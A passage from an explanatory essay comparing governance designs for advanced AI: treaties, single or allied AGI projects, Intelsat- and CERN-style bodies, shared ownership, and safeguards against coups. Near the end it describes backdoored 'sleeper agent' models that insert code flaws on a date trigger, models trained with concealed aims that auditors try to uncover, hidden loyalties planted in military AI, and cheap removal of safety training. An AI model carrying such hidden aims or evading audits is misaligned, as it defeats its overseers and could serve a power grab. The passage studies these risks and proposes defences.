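| MIRI's treaty | The United States and China together | Members, by sanctions, sabotage or attack | Very high over chips and research, but no common army |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Member states, on the agency's findings | Chip-exporting states | Moderate, mostly for inspection |
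| Mutual sabotage | Each great power | Each great power | None |
| The June 2026 order | The US government | The US government | None internationally |

MIRI's treaty would create the most dangerous central authority of these four. Its register would give the location of nearly every large AI cluster, and could serve as a list of targets in a war. Its technical body would decide which research people may do, and its director-general could alone change some of the limits for 30 days. The United States and China could amend the treaty without the consent of the other members. The two countries could use these powers to keep everyone else's AI industry behind their own, even after the danger had passed.

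Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the system, but they think an uncontrolled race is worse because it might leave one to ten people in charge of a superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is near and its makers could control it. If they could not, the danger would be extinction rather than dictatorship, and extinction is the main reason Scher and colleagues give for the treaty. If superintelligence is decades away, the world would bear the risk of abuse for a long time before it got much protection.

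Belfield's agency would be less useful to a tyrant, since it would have inspectors but no weapons and no power to ban research. The risk would increase if members added a feature he discusses that makes chips slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a signed permission. In a dispute unrelated to AI safety, whoever issued the permissions could shut down a country's hospitals and banks if they relied on those chips. Requiring several states to approve a shutdown would make such abuse harder, but would also let a violator's ally block a justified shutdown.

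Mutual sabotage gives no power to a central body, but states could still abuse the power it gives them. To make the threat of sabotage credible, each state would have to place spies and malicious software in its rivals' data centres in advance. A state could use the same access to steal a dangerous model's weights and run the model itself.

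## One AI project or several

Inspections and sanctions can restrain an AI developer only while someone is strong enough to impose them. The first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can, might soon become stronger than the governments trying to restrain it. Who controls the project could then matter more than which rules it had promised to follow.

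### How a developer could become a world authority

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, explains how one AI project could become a world government even if nobody had set out to found one. A developer has to decide whose instructions its AGI follows when the written rules are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AGI can do AI research, it might produce superintelligence while rivals are still working on AGI. Forethought thinks the board could use that lead to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone from catching up. The project would then be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

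This assumes the developer can control its AI. If it can't, the board loses control along with everyone else. Progress must also be fast, last a long time and depend little on outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival follows the same path as the leader six months later. The table shows how many times more capable the leader becomes.

| Time in which AI capability doubles | Leader's advantage if growth continues | Leader's advantage if growth stops after two months |
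|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4 times |

A six-month lead matters little at today's pace of progress, but it would matter a great deal if AI capability doubled every month. If that growth stopped after two months, perhaps because the leader ran out of chips, the rival would catch up six months after the stop. Forethought considers some such acceleration fairly likely, but claims only that nobody can rule out one extreme enough to produce a world government.

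There are good reasons to doubt the extreme version. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and chip factories take years to build. An army needs factories too. It is also unclear how much being 64 times as capable would help against a country with nuclear submarines.

Others could also act before a project's lead became decisive. A private company is the developer least likely to rule the world, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. No higher authority can do that to a government project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment unless the project shared its model's weights. They would have to notice the danger in time and believe that acting was worth the risk.

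### AI in place of soldiers and officials

A small group could seize a country with technology much less advanced than the world's best. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got in and voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited soldiers and police for that quick vote, because they had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

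*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove one protection against coups, which is that people can refuse to take part. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to fight, guard buildings, run ministries and keep the electricity on. If machines do this work, people can no longer stop a coup by refusing.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly order that military AI obey him personally, perhaps during an emergency. A developer's chief executive could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later buys, and the models would behave normally until the coup. Or a few insiders could keep the best models to themselves and use thousands of copies for hacking, strategy and propaganda.

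OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how much power staff have while a company needs them. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Here the staff supported the leader against the board meant to supervise him. If AI systems had been doing the research, neither Altman nor the board would have had much reason to listen to the staff.

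Armies buy equipment slowly, and generals have their own reasons to keep one politician from controlling military machines. But the threat of a coup could come well before AI replaces most soldiers, because coup leaders need only enough loyal force to hold the capital and enough confusion elsewhere to keep other units in their barracks.

### Could AI make a regime permanent?

AI guards would also protect a ruler from his colleagues. Colleagues removed about two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's data. The regime could still change when the ruler died and someone succeeded him, which Caplan thought had softened the worst regimes of the twentieth century.

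*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could solve this problem for a tyrant, or for a democracy that wanted to fix its constitution permanently. A ruler could store a detailed record of his aims and put AI systems in charge of pursuing them. Computers can preserve such a record almost perfectly. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every digit and corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one in a million chance of an error between checks, the chance that two fail together is about three in a trillion. More copies reduce it further. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution might last for millions of years if no outside power could defeat it.

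Even if an AI's original instructions are stored perfectly, they must still be interpreted in new situations. The wording of the US Constitution's commerce clause has not changed since 1788, but judges have changed what it allows. AI judges could also disagree, or they could all inherit the same mistake from training. A system must keep learning to stay competent, but learning might move it away from its founder's aims. Finnveden and colleagues propose keeping copies of the original AI and consulting them whenever a newer one proposes a change. This could slow the drift if the old copies still understood the questions.

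The argument also assumes that a ruler wants to bind his future self and has already removed every serious rival. It suggests that a permanent regime is technically possible but doesn't show that one is likely. Even an imperfect lock-in would matter, though, because in the earlier example of a world state, the share of time under tyranny rose steeply as recovery became less likely.

### The case for and against one Western project

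In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar consider whether the United States should have a single AGI project, either by merging its developers or by shutting down all but the leader. They treat the Western projects as American in practice.

A merger would end the race between American companies, and it might also widen the American lead over China. A developer that is far ahead can stop to test its system without being overtaken. In one version of the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If each project's ability is a random number between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the best two of n projects is 1/(n + 1). With one Chinese project and five American ones, merging the American projects into one would increase the expected gap from 1/7 to 1/3.

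Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a merger would go so smoothly. China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off chips. A single American project would pool the country's computing power, but it could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to announce a pause. Competition between companies helps safety in some ways, because they inspect one another's products and want customers to trust them. Regulation could restrain the worst of the race without a merger.

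Security is just as uncertain. If four companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having their model's weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴). One project with the same defences would have a 10 per cent chance. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would concentrate on it, and a very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. It would still be safer than the four companies unless these factors raised its yearly risk above 34 per cent. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would do more to stop criminals and small states from stealing a model than to stop China, which has the means and would have a stronger motive.

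It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any company has now, and no competitor with the expertise to expose hidden loyalties in its models. It could keep its best systems to itself, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products or lose customers. It would also work more closely with the White House, so the two would almost become a single centre of power. Its founders could require it to sell access widely and submit to oversight, but Davidson and Hadshar ask what would make it obey those rules once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

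For this reason they lean against one project, but they call the question very unclear and think nobody should be confident that a merger would be good. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent. They say that a higher risk could reverse their conclusion, as could evidence that the government can't regulate or secure several companies.

Events since 2024 give some reason to worry about regulation. The White House Accord of September 2026 has no legal force, although the June order against Anthropic showed that the US government can stop a company within days when it wants to. Someone who expects AI to escape control still has reason to hesitate before supporting a merger. A single project would reduce the pressure to race, but its leaders might not use the extra time for safety.

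Some people support merging AI projects because they expect it to happen anyway, as rising training costs mean fewer companies can afford to compete. But if the income from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it, two developers could share the market equally and both profit. Governments can also get the military technology they want through contracts, as they do with aircraft makers, without owning the only developer.

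### Intelsat's voting rules

An international project would let other countries restrain the United States from inside it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends following the precedent of Intelsat, a satellite organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964.

Intelsat owned the first global system of communications satellites. Members invested in it, paid to use it and shared the profits, while companies competed for contracts to build the equipment. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, measured mainly by international telephone traffic. That gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes at first, and a cap on the votes of new members guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent.

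For fourteen kinds of important decision, however, the Americans needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, which meant finding some European support. On some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for ever. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

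The United States got these terms quickly by agreeing to renegotiate them later. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the US vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system, and the American company COMSAT lost its role as Intelsat's manager. Intelsat had reached global coverage in 1969, but it never had a complete monopoly. The Soviet Union started a small rival, countries built their own regional satellites, and undersea fibre-optic cables later took much of the business. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

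### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Companies would develop the AI under contract. Members would need permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times what GPT-4 took, and countries that ignored the limit would lose all AI-related trade. China could join later, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier, although Taiwan makes most of the chips the project would need.

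The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries that kept to the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what aims to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share counted, the United States would need about 15 percentage points more, so the votes of all eight other founders together would be just enough.

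Companies can buy shares but cannot vote, which creates a loophole. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the rule counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could make every major decision alone. MacAskill's summary of the plan closes this loophole by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need five allies. The draft treaty omits that requirement, which would be worth restoring.

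Votes matter only if the United States cannot ignore them. Half the data centres would therefore be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock them.

Cryptographers have known how to share a secret in this way since 1979. For example, an official can split the key 7 among three countries so that any two can recover it. The official picks a line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each country one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two countries can combine their points to draw the line and read off the 7. One country alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through its point could have any value at x = 0. With a suitable curve instead of a line, the same method lets any six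 of nine countries recover a key.

The protection is strongest while the model is in storage. Chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building could try to copy them then. Special hardware can make this harder, but it would have to withstand the engineers of the country that designs most of the chips. A kill switch could stop a data centre, but any copy of the weights made elsewhere would survive. If any founder could use the switch alone, each would also have a veto, with the risk of wrongful blocking that the unilateralist's curse describes.

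The timing is a more basic weakness. MacAskill's agreement would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Renegotiation worked for Intelsat because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. If AGI widened the American lead in AI, Washington would have less reason each year to give up votes, and five years after AGI it might be too late to force Washington to do so. The allies would do better to settle the permanent terms first, while the project still needed their chip-making equipment.

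The plan also excludes most of humanity from control. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a much larger gain than moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31 per cent in the likely member states. Those answers are a reason to design a wider body carefully, but a weak reason to deny people in the other countries a vote on something that could govern them.

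### CERN, an allied project and shared ownership

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, offers a more equal model. Its member states pay according to their income but have one vote each. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so Spain could still read the research between leaving in 1969 and rejoining in 1983. An AGI project could hardly publish its model weights if they were dangerous. It would need secrecy, and Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that this would be hard to maintain with staff from many countries. A joint laboratory would also not stop countries from running their own projects.

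In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the American government to take charge of AGI development through arrangements like its contracts with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and wanted close allies to join. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. But in 1946 Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation, and two years later Britain gave up its right of consent. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, six years after the cutoff, and a junior partner shut out of an AGI project might not have that long to build its own.

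Bostrom's own proposal keeps development in private companies and opens their shares to buyers everywhere, including foreign governments. The host state would set safety rules for the companies to follow and promise not to seize them. He thinks investors in rival countries would then have less reason to sabotage the leading developer. He offers the model for comparison and does not claim much confidence in it.

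Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than a project owned by the American government. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so even if they all had equal stakes in a national project, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is lower, at roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

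That comparison describes profits better than control. In his illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If the founders held 1 per cent of all shares, all of them special, and everybody else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Countries hoping to restrain the company would need special shares of their own, or a limit on how many votes a founder can have.

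*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) reports that critics also doubt the United States could keep a promise not to seize the company. Bostrom replies that investors still buy American government bonds, so they must expect Washington to honour its commitments. But a government that defaults on its bonds saves some interest and loses its credit. That loss might not deter it from seizing the first superintelligence, because it might never need to borrow again afterwards. Another critic, Wei Dai, objects that the plan would reward the founders and early investors who had increased the danger. Bostrom would accept higher taxes on them, but not close to 100 per cent.

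| Design | Owners | Votes | Who controls the weights | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments and private investors | By shareholding; two-thirds for major decisions | Nine founders, six of whom must agree | The draft sets out no procedure |
| CERN for AGI | Member states | One per state | The laboratory, or everyone if it publishes | By giving notice |
| Allied public-private project | American government and its contractors | Washington decides, subject to deals with allies | American government and its contractors | Allies can leave, but without the model |
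| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | By share, with extra votes for some classes | The company, under its host state's laws | By selling its shares |

Selling shares is the easiest of these exits, but it gives no protection against the company afterwards. None of the four designs would let a dissatisfied country leave with a working copy of the latest model. Only such a copy could restore a balance of power, but letting countries take one would also spread a dangerous technology.

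### Spreading AI widely

Some researchers think all these designs wrongly assume that one developer could suddenly gain control of everything. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to adopt AI at a similar pace, because people have to show that a new method is safe and useful in each setting.

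They prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb attacks and recover, to restrictions on who may have AI. Restricting AI to a few organisations would create single points of failure and require enforcement against every developer in the world. The model may also be the wrong place to stop misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but email filters and banks can check for fraud whoever wrote the message.

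The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin reaches a similar position in *My techno-optimism* (2023), with more emphasis on choosing what to build. His "defensive acceleration" would favour technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as air filters that remove viruses, software mathematically proven to be free of certain flaws, and systems that let users check claims online. A world that is hard to attack has less need for a strong central protector and would also be harder for a tyrant to conquer.

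Slow adoption by customers would not prevent every fast-moving danger. The OpenAI agents that broke into websites in 2026 could do so whether or not hospitals or courts had adopted them. A government could use AI on its own citizens while most companies were still testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is stronger on how fast AI will change the economy than on how fast a determined group could misuse it.

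Defence also takes time. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and one company designed its vaccine within days, but Britain did not approve the first fully tested vaccine until December. By then about 1.5 million people had died. AI could shorten the design stage further without shortening the trials or the years it takes to fit better ventilation in millions of buildings.

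The time defenders have depends on how quickly a dangerous ability becomes cheap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training a given model falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in a little over four years, which might be enough time to repair much of the world's important software. But if the developer publishes the weights, or somebody steals them, others can use the model immediately.

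Treating abilities separately could narrow the disagreement. Developers could release most models widely but delay the few abilities that help someone make a pandemic, while giving hospitals, vaccine makers and security teams early access. Even Buterin allows for central control if legal liability proves too weak. In 2025 he suggested that large AI chips could require weekly permission from several international bodies, which could then cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

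### Safeguards that suit either choice

Davidson and Hadshar think that choosing between one project and several matters less than doing either one well. A single project could train and test models, then let many companies adapt and sell them. Several projects could be required to get a common body's approval before training much more capable models. To stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, governments could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model. Effective computing power also counts improvements in method. If computing power stayed the same and methods improved threefold each year, this rule would limit the leader's advantage to about two years.

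Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour from their largest models. Testing a model before it is sold may therefore miss a loyalty that appears only on a particular date or after a particular command.

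Auditors are better at finding a model's hidden aims when they have more access to it. Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. One experiment is little reason for confidence in audits, since a skilled insider might hide a loyalty far better. But it suggests that an auditor who can use only the public version of a model cannot give an army or a foreign government much assurance.

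Developers can also train models to refuse to help anyone seize power. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to refuse even if Anthropic gives the order. This would partly replace the check once provided by soldiers and clerks who could refuse. But whoever controls a model's weights can retrain it. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) reports removing the safety training from a model with 13 billion weights for less than $200. Refusals therefore restrain a model's users, but they restrain its owners only if no small group can retrain it alone. A project could require several officials from different institutions to approve each change to a model, and have auditors confirm that the version in use is the approved one.

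Even a model that nobody had tampered with would have to judge who was seizing power from whom. Yoon claimed that his decree was lawful, and his soldiers had to decide what to do before any court had ruled. Different soldiers could make different choices, but thousands of copies of one model would probably all make the same one. If an army used models from several independent developers, a single bad judgement or hidden loyalty would be less likely to determine what all its machines did. A single project could offer that protection only if it kept separate teams, separate training data and separate command over the resulting models.
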